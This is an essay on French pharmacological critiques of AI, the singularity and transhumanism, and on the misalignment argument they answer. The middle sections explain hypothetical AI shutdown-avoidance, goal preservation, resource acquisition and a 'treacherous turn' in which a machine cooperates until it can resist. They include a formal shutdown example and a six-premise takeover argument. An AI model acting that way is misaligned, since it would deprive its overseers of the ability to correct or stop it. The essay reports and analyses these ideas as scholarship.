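# French pharmacological critiques of the singularity, superintelligence and transhumanism

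## Who the critics are and the terms they use

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler started the pharmacological critique of artificial intelligence, a current in the philosophy of technology that his students and collaborators continue. Its name comes from the Greek word *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison. Stiegler applied the word to every technical object, because each can build up or destroy human capacities. He and the writers around him have directed much of their criticism at three ideas that circulate in Silicon Valley: the technological singularity (a supposed point after which self-improving machine intelligence makes change too fast to foresee), superintelligence (an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly all domains of interest) and transhumanism (the movement to use technology to lift the biological limits of human life).

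Faced with a program that writes essays, people who worry about superintelligence ask what a far more capable successor would do to us if it pursued aims its makers never intended. Stiegler's circle asks what the program is already doing to a student who has not written an essay unaided for three years. The philosopher Anne Alombert has punned that the real danger is the elimination of singularities, not the technological singularity, a line one of her interviewers reads back to her in Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026), *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*. By singularities she means particular ways of speaking, new theorems, new styles of painting, and anything else that takes a field in a direction nobody could have predicted from averages.

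The critics think that talk of a future uncontrollable machine distracts from the machines people use now. They therefore treat the two worries as rivals, although a population could lose the habit of writing this decade and face an uncontrollable machine in the next. Alombert says that comparisons between human and artificial intelligence often depoliticize the issue by leaving out who builds the systems and who profits from them.

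### The core group, its allies and the other French critics

Stiegler (1952–2020) came to philosophy in prison. In *Philosophising by Accident* he describes his five years in jail, in Toulouse and then at Muret, from 1978 to 1983, as years of philosophical practice. He was jailed for armed robbery and later became deputy director general of INA, the French radio and television archive, according to the introduction to Ballast's *Bernard Stiegler : « Le capitalisme conduit à une automatisation généralisée »* (2019). He was a student of Jacques Derrida, the philosopher of deconstruction. In 2005 he co-founded Ars Industrialis, an association that wanted an industrial policy for the technologies of reading, writing and communication so that marketing would not be the only force shaping them. In 2006 he founded the Institut de recherche et d'innovation at the Centre Pompidou in Paris.

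His main work, *Technics and Time* (three volumes, 1994 to 2001), is about memory and time. e-flux's *In Memory of Bernard* dates the start of his political writing to the third volume, and adds that he opposed short-term production for profit rather than industry itself. *What Makes Life Worth Living: On Pharmacology* appeared in 2010, *Automatic Society* in 2015 and *The Age of Disruption* in 2016.

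Yuk Hui studied computer engineering in Hong Kong and philosophy in London, where he wrote his doctorate under Stiegler. He is not French but builds on a French tradition, and he draws on Chinese thought as well as European philosophy. His books include *On the Existence of Digital Objects* (2016), *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016) and *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019).

Alombert teaches philosophy at Université Paris 8. She sat on the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the French government on digital policy, from 2021 to 2025, according to *Anne Alombert*, the university's list of her posts and publications. She published *Schizophrénie numérique* in 2023, and *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity") and *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler* in 2025. She also co-wrote *Bifurquer* (2020), which Stiegler edited in the last year of his life.

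These three form the core, though they do not agree on everything. Two scientists are close to them: Giuseppe Longo, a mathematician who works on the limits of computation, and Maël Montévil, a theoretical biologist. Longo and Montévil wrote *Perspectives on Organisms* (2014) together, and Montévil edited a volume with Alombert in 2021. The philosophers mostly take from the two scientists an argument about entropy and about what living things do that a calculation cannot. A reader can accept that argument and still reject Stiegler's philosophy, or the reverse.

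Three other French critics address the same subjects without relying on Stiegler's concepts of exosomatization and proletarianization, so objections to his vocabulary don't affect their arguments. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist, criticizes the singularity from within the field that is supposed to produce it in *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017). *Demain les posthumains* (2009), by the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, is about the wish to leave the human condition behind. The essayist Éric Sadin published *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* in 2018.

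### Pharmakon

Stiegler used the example of satellite navigation, and most of his terms apply to it. A driver who follows it every day takes fewer wrong turns, but after some years she may be unable to cross her own city without it.

Plato describes the same exchange for writing in the *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the art of writing as a *pharmakon* for memory. Thamus answers that writing will weaken memory, because people who rely on external marks will stop exercising their own. In *Making a Mouk*, Stiegler (2016) distinguishes *anamnesis*, knowledge that a person can work out again for herself, from *hypomnesis*, an external aid such as writing, which can get in the way of *anamnesis*. He says that a computer executing a program repeats something without knowing it in the sense of *anamnesis*, and so do people who follow a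 procedure with no idea whether it is correct. The driver who turns left because a voice tells her to is also following a procedure in this way.

Wark and Soncul (2023), in *A Media-Theoretical Armamentarium*, give the usual gloss, that *pharmakon* means remedy or poison depending on the context. Stiegler makes the stronger claim that a *pharmakon* is both at once, and for the same reason. According to Ars Industrialis' *Vocabulary*, it has healing power to the extent that it has destructive power. A navigation system, for example, helps a driver by sparing her the work of finding the way, but doing that work is what kept her able to find it. The *Vocabulary* also stresses a third Greek sense, the scapegoat. A society that takes no care over a technique ends up blaming someone for the harm.

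Against Plato, Derrida argued in his essay "Plato's Pharmacy" that philosophical dialogue needs aids such as writing, because living memory depends on the lifeless marks that are supposed to threaten it. Stiegler agrees, and in Ars Industrialis' *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis* he supports the point from Plato's *Meno*, where a slave boy with no schooling works out a geometrical proof from a figure drawn in the sand. The boy's attention slips and his thoughts pass, but the figure keeps each step visible while he takes the next. (Stiegler says the boy draws the figure. In the dialogue Socrates draws it, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The boy's reasoning therefore depends on the kind of outside aid that can also weaken thinking.

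In June 2020, six weeks before his death, Stiegler complained in an interview that Derrida has nothing positive to say about the *pharmakon*. For Stiegler, the decisive question is how to turn a poison into a remedy. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein (2024) published the interview as *Bernard Stiegler*.

### Exosomatization and memory in artefacts

Stiegler denies that the driver has any natural abilities to go back to if she switches the device off. He borrows from Alfred Lotka, a mathematical biologist who in 1945 contrasted evolution inside the body with "exosomatic" evolution, in which a living being makes organs outside its body. Stiegler calls the making of these organs "exosomatization", and the term covers flints, road maps and satnavs. Ross (2021), in *Psychopolitical Anaphylaxis*, stresses that humans cannot survive without such organs.

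Just after the Second World War, Lotka warned that people had perfected the organs that sense and act while the "adjustors" lagged far behind, so that means of preserving life had become means of destroying it. Ross reads the adjustors as knowledge, wisdom and care. In the driver's case, the receivers and maps improved within a few years, and people had no time to settle, through schooling or custom, how much of the route a driver should still be able to find for herself.

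Stiegler bases a further step on the work of the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, who argued that the human brain has hardly changed since the Neanderthals while tools have changed enormously, so the later development must have taken place outside the body. Stiegler concludes that humans have three memories where other animals have two. The genome carries the memory of the species, and the nervous system carries that of the individual. The third is held in artefacts, because a shaped flint preserves the gesture that shaped it and passes it on to people who never met the maker. Nobody made flints to store memory, but people do make writing and, much later, navigation databases for that purpose.

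When a driver's phone dies, she finds that she doesn't know the way to her sister's house or her sister's telephone number, because she had relied on the phone to store them. Stiegler suggests that this knowledge may be better described as displaced than lost. A company can own, sell or alter it where it is now stored, which is how his theory about flint tools extends to the digital industries.

### Proletarianization and noetic life

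In this vocabulary, proletarianization means the loss of knowledge when that knowledge passes into machines. Stiegler found the idea in Adam Smith and Marx, who described how, once a machine reproduces a craftsman's movements, the worker serves the machine and no longer needs to know what it does. *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* dates his first use of the word to 2001 and reports that by 2004 he distinguished the loss of three kinds of knowledge: how to make things, how to live and how to theorize. Because the term has little to do with wages, a well-paid engineer can be a proletarian in Stiegler's sense if the software does the reasoning and the engineer only accepts the result.

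In the driver's case, somebody breaks the skill of finding a route into explicit steps, a machine carries them out, and the driver stops practising. Stiegler expected this to continue until the car steered itself and the driver lost the skill of driving too.

He offers this as an illustration, without measuring it. Whether people lose such skills, and how fast, is an empirical question. Alombert relies on an MIT preprint in which people used to ChatGPT found it harder to write alone afterwards, though she acknowledges that the study may not be representative. One could also reply that the driver is now free to think about something better than street names. Stiegler could accept this, since he held that exteriorized memory extends human knowledge as well as escaping human control. He would ask whether people had in fact developed any new knowledge around the device.

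Stiegler most fears the loss of noetic life. "Noetic" comes from the Greek for intellect and refers to thought in the full sense, which for Stiegler always depends on artefacts and on other people. Ross traces an important qualification to Aristotle, that a noetic soul is always capable of thought but actually thinks only now and then, and keeps falling back. The driver relies on habit for most of any journey, with or without a satnav, but she thinks when she doubts the instruction and works out another way. A technique does noetic damage when it makes such moments rarer, so the critics do not need to claim that people thought constantly before computers.

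### Why a technique is never simply good or bad

In the 2020 interview, Stiegler said that no *pharmakon* is bad in itself, not even the atomic bomb. When his interviewers objected that heroin and caffeine differ as substances, he maintained that effects depend on circumstances, above all on whether people adopt a technique or merely adapt to it. On this view, someone with experience can adopt morphine by using it against pain for a short time at the right dose, while someone without experience adapts to the drug and may become addicted. Adoption takes time, and he thought that digital products now arrive too quickly to allow for it.

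This view differs in two ways from the familiar one that tools are neutral and everything depends on the user. First, Stiegler said that a *pharmakon* is a relationship rather than an object, and that the relationship changes the person in it, as years of using a hammer change a mason's body and mind. Second, Alombert adds that what designers build a system to do matters as well as how people use it. She contrasts a chatbot that gives ready-made answers without sources with a small tool she helped develop, which finds the moment in a video when someone says a given word. Both automate part of a search, but the video tool leaves the user to look and judge. A navigation system could likewise show the whole map and let the driver choose.

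The doctrine is also compatible with banning a technique. The *Vocabulary* accepts that a society may be unable to adopt a particular technique under its own geographical and biological conditions, and it names nuclear power as the case that raises the question. Such a ban rests on a judgement about circumstances and does not require the technique to be evil by nature.

Anyone who calls a critique pharmacological must therefore look for the remedy as well as the poison. For Ars Industrialis, pharmacology should begin with what the thing does for people and has to end in prescriptions, meaning shared practices of care. The glossary's model is Alcoholics Anonymous as the anthropologist Gregory Bateson described it, where treatment starts by acknowledging what drink does for the drinker. Stiegler also doubted that individuals could manage digital techniques on their own, and put his hopes in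 local groups whose members help each other.

Alombert's recent work tests how far this obligation reaches. Her interviewer Philippe Lemoine asked why a follower of Stiegler would put "stupidity" in a title and start with the poison. She answered that she was countering people who promote AI as a remedy for everything, and that generative AI as the large companies now deploy it rests on an "intrinsically toxic" industrial and economic model. She considers algorithms themselves ambivalent, so she looks for the remedy mainly in other systems: Wikipedia, the deliberation platform Pol.is, the collaborative recommendation project Tournesol, and small specialized models. Yet when Henri Verdier, who also took part in the conversation, mentioned students who load their course notes into a model and have it coach them for exams, she agreed that teachers should encourage such active uses. That is hard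 to reconcile with the word "intrinsically", unless the toxicity lies in the business and students can still benefit from the program.

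## Transhumanism, the singularity and misaligned superintelligence in their advocates' terms

Transhumanism is a view about what people should want, while the singularity is a forecast. The argument about misaligned superintelligence is a conditional claim that people will probably lose control of a certain kind of machine if they build it in a certain way. An objection to one of the three may not apply to the others. For example, showing that a life of three hundred years would be tedious does not refute the forecast or the argument about control, and a forecaster who gets the date wrong may still be right about what the machine would do once it was built.

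### Transhumanism

In *Transhumanism* (2015), a reprint of his 1957 essay, the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley, first director-general of UNESCO, suggests the word as a name for the belief that humanity as a whole can rise above its present condition. He glosses it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He thinks nearly everyone lives far below capacity, and his remedies are better schooling, towns that are not ugly, limits on population growth and techniques of spiritual experience that people could learn as they learn tennis. He gives machines no special role. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) describes the project as an attempt at a "religion for the future" that joined the humanist idea of a human essence to the evolutionary idea that humans are unfinished.

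*Julian Huxley and Transhumanism* traces the modern sense of "transhumanism" to the philosopher Max More and his Extropy Institute. In a 1990 essay, More defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek to use science and technology to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form and limits. His definition drops Huxley's condition of "man remaining man". More argues that we owe no respect to limits such as ageing and our narrow memories, because natural selection did not produce them for our benefit.

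The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the movement a careful defence. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), death from ageing is represented by a dragon that eats thousands of people a day. Over the centuries, people build a bureaucracy to deliver the victims and a philosophy to explain why being eaten gives life meaning. When they finally kill the dragon, they regret only that they waited. Bostrom's point is that people who have grown used to a horror can mistake their acceptance of it for wisdom.

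Bostrom and Toby Ord turned this suspicion into a procedure, the "reversal test" (2006). Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence. If she thinks it would also be bad to lower it, she needs to explain why the present level happens to be the best one, since evolution did not select for what is best. The test shifts the burden of proof to her but does not show that any enhancement is desirable. Bostrom and Ord accept that she may be able to meet this burden, for instance by pointing to the drawbacks of the transition. A follower of Stiegler could make that argument, because Stiegler's complaint about disruption is that institutions get no time to form around a technique.

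### The singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good worked out the central argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) starts from the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

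The step from "it could design a better one" to an explosion needs a further assumption about how hard each improvement is. Suppose that every generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last. If the first takes a year to design its successor, the second six months, the third three months and so on, then the whole endless series fits into two years, at least until physics gets in the way. If each takes twice as long as the one before, progress slows to a crawl. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but his definition of the machine doesn't settle which series is the real one. (The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that could grow like this at all.)

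In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expects the intervals between major advances to keep shortening. He argues that natural selection tests an idea by building an animal and seeing whether it survives, while humans run the test in their heads, thousands of times faster. By analogy, minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. We could not predict what they would do, which is why he calls their arrival a singularity. He lists four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", networks that do, close coupling of people with computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He writes that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

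Vinge also argues that nobody could prevent the singularity. Every advance in automation gives its owner a military or economic advantage, so a law against superhuman machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first. But he concedes that the singularity may never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers might also find the design work too complex to automate.

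In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts the singularity from the growth of computing power. He plots how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The line bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, which means that the growth rate is itself rising. He explains this by a "law of accelerating returns", under which each generation of technology provides the tools for making the next, and a new kind of hardware takes over when the old one reaches its limit. He predicts human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when the non-biological intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He expects people to merge with these machines and eventually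 copy their minds into them.

Kurzweil's best evidence is that the trend continued through several complete changes of hardware. This is stronger evidence than critics who call him a prophet usually admit, but it concerns the price of calculation. An exponential curve also has no special point on it, so Kurzweil chose the threshold that he places in 2045. I. J. Good wrongly predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, but his argument for the intelligence explosion doesn't include a date.

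### What "goal" means in the misalignment argument

Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes the passage and objects that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits. Proponents of the misalignment argument try to explain why docility would be hard to obtain, starting from a deliberately minimal definition of a goal.

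A chess program steers games towards positions in which it has won. If its opponent blocks one route, it finds another. Saying that winning is its goal describes this pattern, in which the moves vary with the obstacles but the outcome stays the same. It doesn't imply that the program is conscious or that winning matters to it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use chess programs to argue that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that selects actions likely to achieve some goal, and in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) he adds that he doesn't care whether it consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

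Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, goes further and allows for an "optimization process" so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs or desires. He also warns against reading human passions into machines, as when someone says that a car didn't want to start. Whether present systems have goals even in this thin sense is a separate question.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

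Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A final goal is one pursued for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which leaves out most of what Stiegler calls noetic. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and still have counting grains of sand on a beach as its final goal.

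Bostrom can grant almost all of the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a machine might plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them. Refusing to call such a machine intelligent or rational would not make it any worse at achieving its goals. The accelerationist philosopher Nick Land still rejects Bostrom's thesis.

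Bostrom accepts some small exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent machine whose goal was to be stupid would soon lose its intelligence. More importantly, the thesis is about which goals are possible, and leaves open whether all goals are equally likely or equally easy to build in. *General Purpose Intelligence* tries to close part of this gap by arguing that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

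The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because achieving them would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

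Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already described such tendencies, which he expects in advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while switched off, so almost any action that keeps it running serves that goal better than one that lets somebody unplug it, and it would tend to preserve itself without being programmed to. Bostrom adopts the idea but objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that we wouldn't say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though most adults file them.

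Omohundro and Bostrom also disagree about how much pressure AI systems face to become rational. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore keeps driving in circles, burning fuel. Because inconsistent preferences waste resources in this way, he expects self-improving systems to remove them until they behave like the rational agents of economic theory. Bostrom answers that an agent loses little by keeping an inconsistency if it never meets anyone able to exploit it.

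Bostrom's most striking example of resource acquisition is a machine with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more matter and energy to check that there really are 32, and then to verify that check. Each round adds less certainty than the last, but the machine has no reason to stop if it values nothing else and gives up nothing by using the resources. Bostrom says that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily obtain the technology for it, or that have equally powerful rivals.

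### A worked example: shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this reasoning mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a small example in the spirit of their theorems, an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it enters a room with three doors, A, B and C, each leading to a different state in which it can remain for good. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four final states and ignores what happens on the way, so the best policy is whichever leads to the highest number.

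If the four numbers are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero, and shutdown and the other three states each have a one in four chance of getting the highest number. The best policy goes left only when shutdown has the highest number, so it avoids shutdown in three cases out of four. With n doors on the right, it avoids shutdown in n/(n + 1) of cases, which is 99 per cent for 99 doors.

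The rewards don't have to be drawn at random. Any four different numbers, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and exactly six of these give shutdown the 4. Turner and colleagues likewise count how many rearrangements of a reward function favour each action, so they don't need to assume any particular distribution.

No reward function in the example penalizes shutdown as such. Shutdown is the best final state in only a quarter of cases, but the same is true of door A. The difference is that a single step to shutdown rules out every other final state, whereas going right lets the agent choose among the doors later. Turner and colleagues therefore define power as how well an agent can do from its current state, averaged over many goals. If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the shutdown state offers 1/2 on average, and the room with three doors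 offers 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws. They also consider the video game *Pac-Man* with its rules of movement but without its scoring. Under most of the scoring rules that could replace the original, an agent that maximizes its average reward still does best by not letting the ghosts catch it immediately.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorems apply to optimal policies in a finite world where the agent can see everything relevant. Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the optimality requirement. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), their newer theorem covers any decision procedure that can be re-aimed at different goals within a family, but it still describes a tendency across the space of goals, not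 a fact about any one machine.

The main difficulty in applying the result to a real system is that developers don't choose reward functions at random. They could try to make shutdown on request the highest-scoring outcome, and in the example above an agent with that reward function goes left every time. Counting all possible goals doesn't show which ones training tends to produce, and that is what matters for a real system.

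Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. Many different goals fit, because they can agree about the situations the agent met in training and still differ about others. Suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Swapping the values of states the agent never visited turns a goal that favours shutting down there into one that favours carrying on and fits the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that this conclusion assumes, roughly, that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit. Real training may strongly favour some of them over others. According to *The Veto Variable*, Turner himself has argued that trained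 policies do not optimize reward in the first place.

An agent could avoid shutdown without taking over anything. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes them for doing so "without extended argument". The conjecture would follow if disempowering people were the machine's best way to avoid shutdown, but hiding a copy of itself might be enough. The formal work therefore supports the more modest claim that, for a wide range of goals, irreversibly losing options is usually a bad move. It does not establish how probable a catastrophe is.

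### Why developers might not get the goals they want

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley make their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that engineers grow a modern AI system instead of designing it part by part. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, but nobody specifies what the system should pursue, and nobody can yet work this out from the numbers. They use human evolution as a model for what may go wrong. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped. It produced creatures who like sweetness, and who now make calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might end up steering towards something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training.

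One objection is that AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect the results and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can only correct a system while it is too weak to resist, and that its behaviour at that stage may be a poor guide to its later behaviour. Bostrom had made the same point in a 2012 paper, where a machine whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more digits, and stops when destroying them would yield more. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this a "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop its development by treaty. The evolutionary comparison falls well short of justifying their certainty, since it shows how training can produce results that developers did not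 intend, but not how often it does.

### Accepting one thesis without the others

The same people have often held all three views. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for the singularity. Critics therefore have some reason to treat them as one current of thought, but the logical links between the views are weak.

Someone who thinks that Kurzweil's dates are numerology and that copying a mind into a computer is incoherent could still accept the argument about misaligned superintelligence that runs from Omohundro to Yudkowsky and Soares. That argument does not mention uploading or depend on when the machine arrives. The Berkeley organization, then called the Singularity Institute, said that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would happen. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and would not be solved by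 Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The argument does not strictly need an explosion either. A machine that people improved slowly over fifty years could still end up more capable than they are, although they would have longer to notice what it was steering towards.

Someone might accept the singularity but reject the claim that it is dangerous. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds that "singularity" covers two scenarios that writers constantly confuse. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, Kurzweil's, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. Vinge thought this second path was probably the easier one. A transhumanist of Huxley's sort can doubt that either scenario will happen and still campaign for better schools.

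Eden also reports that in almost all serious versions of the machine scenario, the danger is indifference, rather than robots coming to hate their makers as in films. A machine could find a use for the matter and energy on which human lives depend. Without dates or any hope of immortality, the argument requires six premises and concludes that if people build superintelligence with methods like today's, they will probably lose control of it, perhaps fatally.

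1. People can build a machine that far surpasses them at prediction and planning in nearly all domains.
2. Such a machine will have goals in the thin sense: across many situations, and around many obstacles, it will steer towards some outcomes and away from others.
3. High intelligence does not by itself make those outcomes good for human beings (orthogonality).
4. The methods by which developers train the machine do not reliably give it the goals they intend, and tests on weaker systems do not reliably reveal the difference.
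5. For most of the goals it might then have, the machine would do better by avoiding shutdown, preserving its goals and acquiring resources, at people's expense where necessary (instrumental convergence).
6. Once the machine is capable enough, people will not be able to stop or correct it.

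## The French public controversy over transhumanism in the 2010s

In the 2010s, most French readers first encountered the argument about misaligned machines in a public dispute about living for centuries, choosing children's genes and Google's ambitions. Most participants in that dispute were arguing for or against transhumanism.

### From Besnier's book to the Villani report

Rey (2019), in *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, cites research that traces the word "transhumanism" to the French engineer Jean Coutrot, who used it at the end of the 1930s, well before Huxley's essay. But the movement that French writers discussed in the 2010s came from California and Oxford. Besnier introduced it to general readers in *Demain les posthumains* in 2009 (reissued in 2012). The Association française transhumaniste, also called Technoprog, was founded in 2010. It wants everyone to live longer in good health,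 with public health systems distributing the benefits. In 2011 Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon who had co-founded the medical website Doctissimo, published *La Mort de la mort* ("The Death of Death"), about how genetics and computing would change medicine.

Lacroix (2014) went to California for *Philosophie magazine* to interview doctors, programmers and theorists connected with Singularity University, an institute that Kurzweil co-founded. The report, *Sauvegardez votre vie (pour l'éternité) !*, ran in a dossier headed "Liberté/Inégalité/Immortalité".

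Most of the books came out between 2016 and 2018. In 2016 Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former education minister, published *La Révolution transhumaniste*, and Alexandre and Besnier published a debate, *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* Ganascia's book on the singularity and Alexandre's *La Guerre des intelligences* appeared in 2017. In 2018 the biologist Jacques Testart and the journalist Agnès Rousseaux published *Au péril de l'humain*, and Olivier Rey, a mathematician and philosopher, published *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme*. In the same period Stiegler attacked transhumanism as nihilism and Sadin attacked AI over the claim that it states the truth, but the wider public controversy did not depend on either of them.

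Politicians took up AI at the same time. OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology, heard Ganascia in the first round table of its inquiry. It called for a "demystified" AI in the title of its 2017 report. In March 2018 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani submitted his report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, to the government. Kyrou (2018) reads the report as suggesting that nobody can make sense of AI's future without Frankenstein, HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Its recommendations are more practical and deal with data, research institutes, jobs, ecology and ethics.

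### The case for catching up

The promoters' best argument was about medicine. Daniel Kraft, who ran the medical programmes at Singularity University, told Lacroix that a complete scan of one patient produces 2,400 images and 20 gigabytes of data. No doctor can analyse that much data and combine it with a genome and a series of blood tests, so software will have to do it, and whoever owns the software will control a large part of medicine. Apple and Google had both announced health platforms that June. Lacroix came away thinking that Europe's economies were fragile.

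Alexandre extended the reasoning from hospitals to people. In *La Guerre des intelligences* he argues that cheap machine intelligence will take away the economic value of anyone who can't complement it. He thinks schools are too slow to close the gap and expects parents to turn to embryo selection and later to brain implants. In his view, a country that banned these techniques would fall behind its rivals. Besnier (2023) recalls in *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain* that Alexandre offered the public only two options, to board the train of artificial intelligence or to stay on the platform as "chimpanzees of the future".

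The point about health data is the stronger half of this case because it needs no new biology. The Villani report made a similar point when it urged France and Europe to pool data and reduce their dependence on American and Chinese firms. The point about enhancement is weaker because it assumes that the techniques would work. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Cell* that, given what geneticists then knew, choosing the embryo with the best genetic score would yield an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. A country could forgo so small a gain without losing a war of intelligences.

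The promises of very long life were weaker still. Sonia Arrison, a consultant, expected her children to live to 150. Lacroix objected that medicine has brought more people close to the maximum human lifespan but has never raised that maximum. There were centenarians in antiquity, and nobody seems to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. Arrison replied that medicine had so far mostly fought infections. She said that replacing worn-out tissues would be different, which might be true but was only a hope.

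### Regulation or refusal

Ferry wanted to regulate human enhancement. He distinguished two projects that he thought his opponents confused. One uses biology to improve human beings and continues the Enlightenment belief that people are perfectible. The other, Kurzweil's, would merge humans with machines into something no longer human, and Ferry rejected it. He argued that a general ban would fail because there is no clear line between treatment and enhancement, and because patients can travel to countries with looser laws. He therefore wanted legislators to decide on each technique separately, preferably at European level.

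Ferry's case-by-case procedure is a sensible way to write a law on gene editing, but Besnier objects to the history behind it. He says transhumanists are not heirs of the Enlightenment, because progress is continuous and keeps humanity going, whereas they hope for a mutation. Ferry could answer that this describes only the project he rejects. Besnier's other objection is harder to answer, because it concerns the combined effect of the improvements, and Ferry's procedure has no step for assessing that. Transhumanists propose to do away with birth as we know it, suffering, disease, ageing and death. Any one of these proposals can pass for medicine, but a being changed in all five ways would no longer be human.

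Besnier also asks why anybody would want this. He borrows an answer from the philosopher Günther Anders, who thought people had begun to feel ashamed of being less perfect than their own products. Unlike a manufactured object, which can be replaced by an identical one, a person is unique and therefore dies. Anders called the resulting distress the "malaise of singularity", and told of a dying man who asked whether he could be preserved like tinned fruit. "Singularity" here means a person's uniqueness, as it does in Alombert's pun, and the transhumanists in Besnier's account want to be rid of it.

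Unlike Besnier, Rey doesn't take the most spectacular promises seriously. He recalls that engineers first called computers "electronic brains", and that transhumanists then reversed the metaphor and took the brain for a computer they could upgrade or copy. Funding from large companies doesn't make such projects credible, he argues, because a project that never succeeds can still help a firm's present business. He gives the example of Google, which had formed alliances with Pfizer, Novartis and Sanofi.

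Rey's most original argument starts from the word "cyborg". Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced it in 1960, when they proposed altering astronauts' bodies to suit space instead of supplying them with an earthly environment there. Rey thinks transhumanism now proposes the same thing for people on a planet that is becoming unfit to live on. He adds that transhumanists would enhance individuals one at a time without considering what a society of enhanced people would be like. This last criticism applies to Alexandre, who thinks in terms of competition, but it is unfair to the Association française transhumaniste, whose whole programme is about access.

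Of all the opponents, Testart was the closest to techniques that doctors already used, and his objection doesn't depend on speculation about uploading. He had helped produce the first French test-tube baby in 1982 and later turned against the uses he thought his field was leading to. He feared that once clinics could make embryos cheaply and in large numbers, parents would sort them by their genes. The result would be eugenics without compulsion by the state or anyone else.

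The most radical opponents refused to distinguish good versions of transhumanism from bad ones. *Écrasons l'infâme*, by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble collective that opposes industrial technology, attacks the Catholic University of Lille for holding seminars on "transhumanism(s)" in 2016 and 2017. For the collective, using the plural meant conceding that an acceptable transhumanism might exist. This is a shrewd point about vocabulary, but it doesn't explain why Huxley's wish for better schools should be condemned along with Kurzweil's wish to copy minds.

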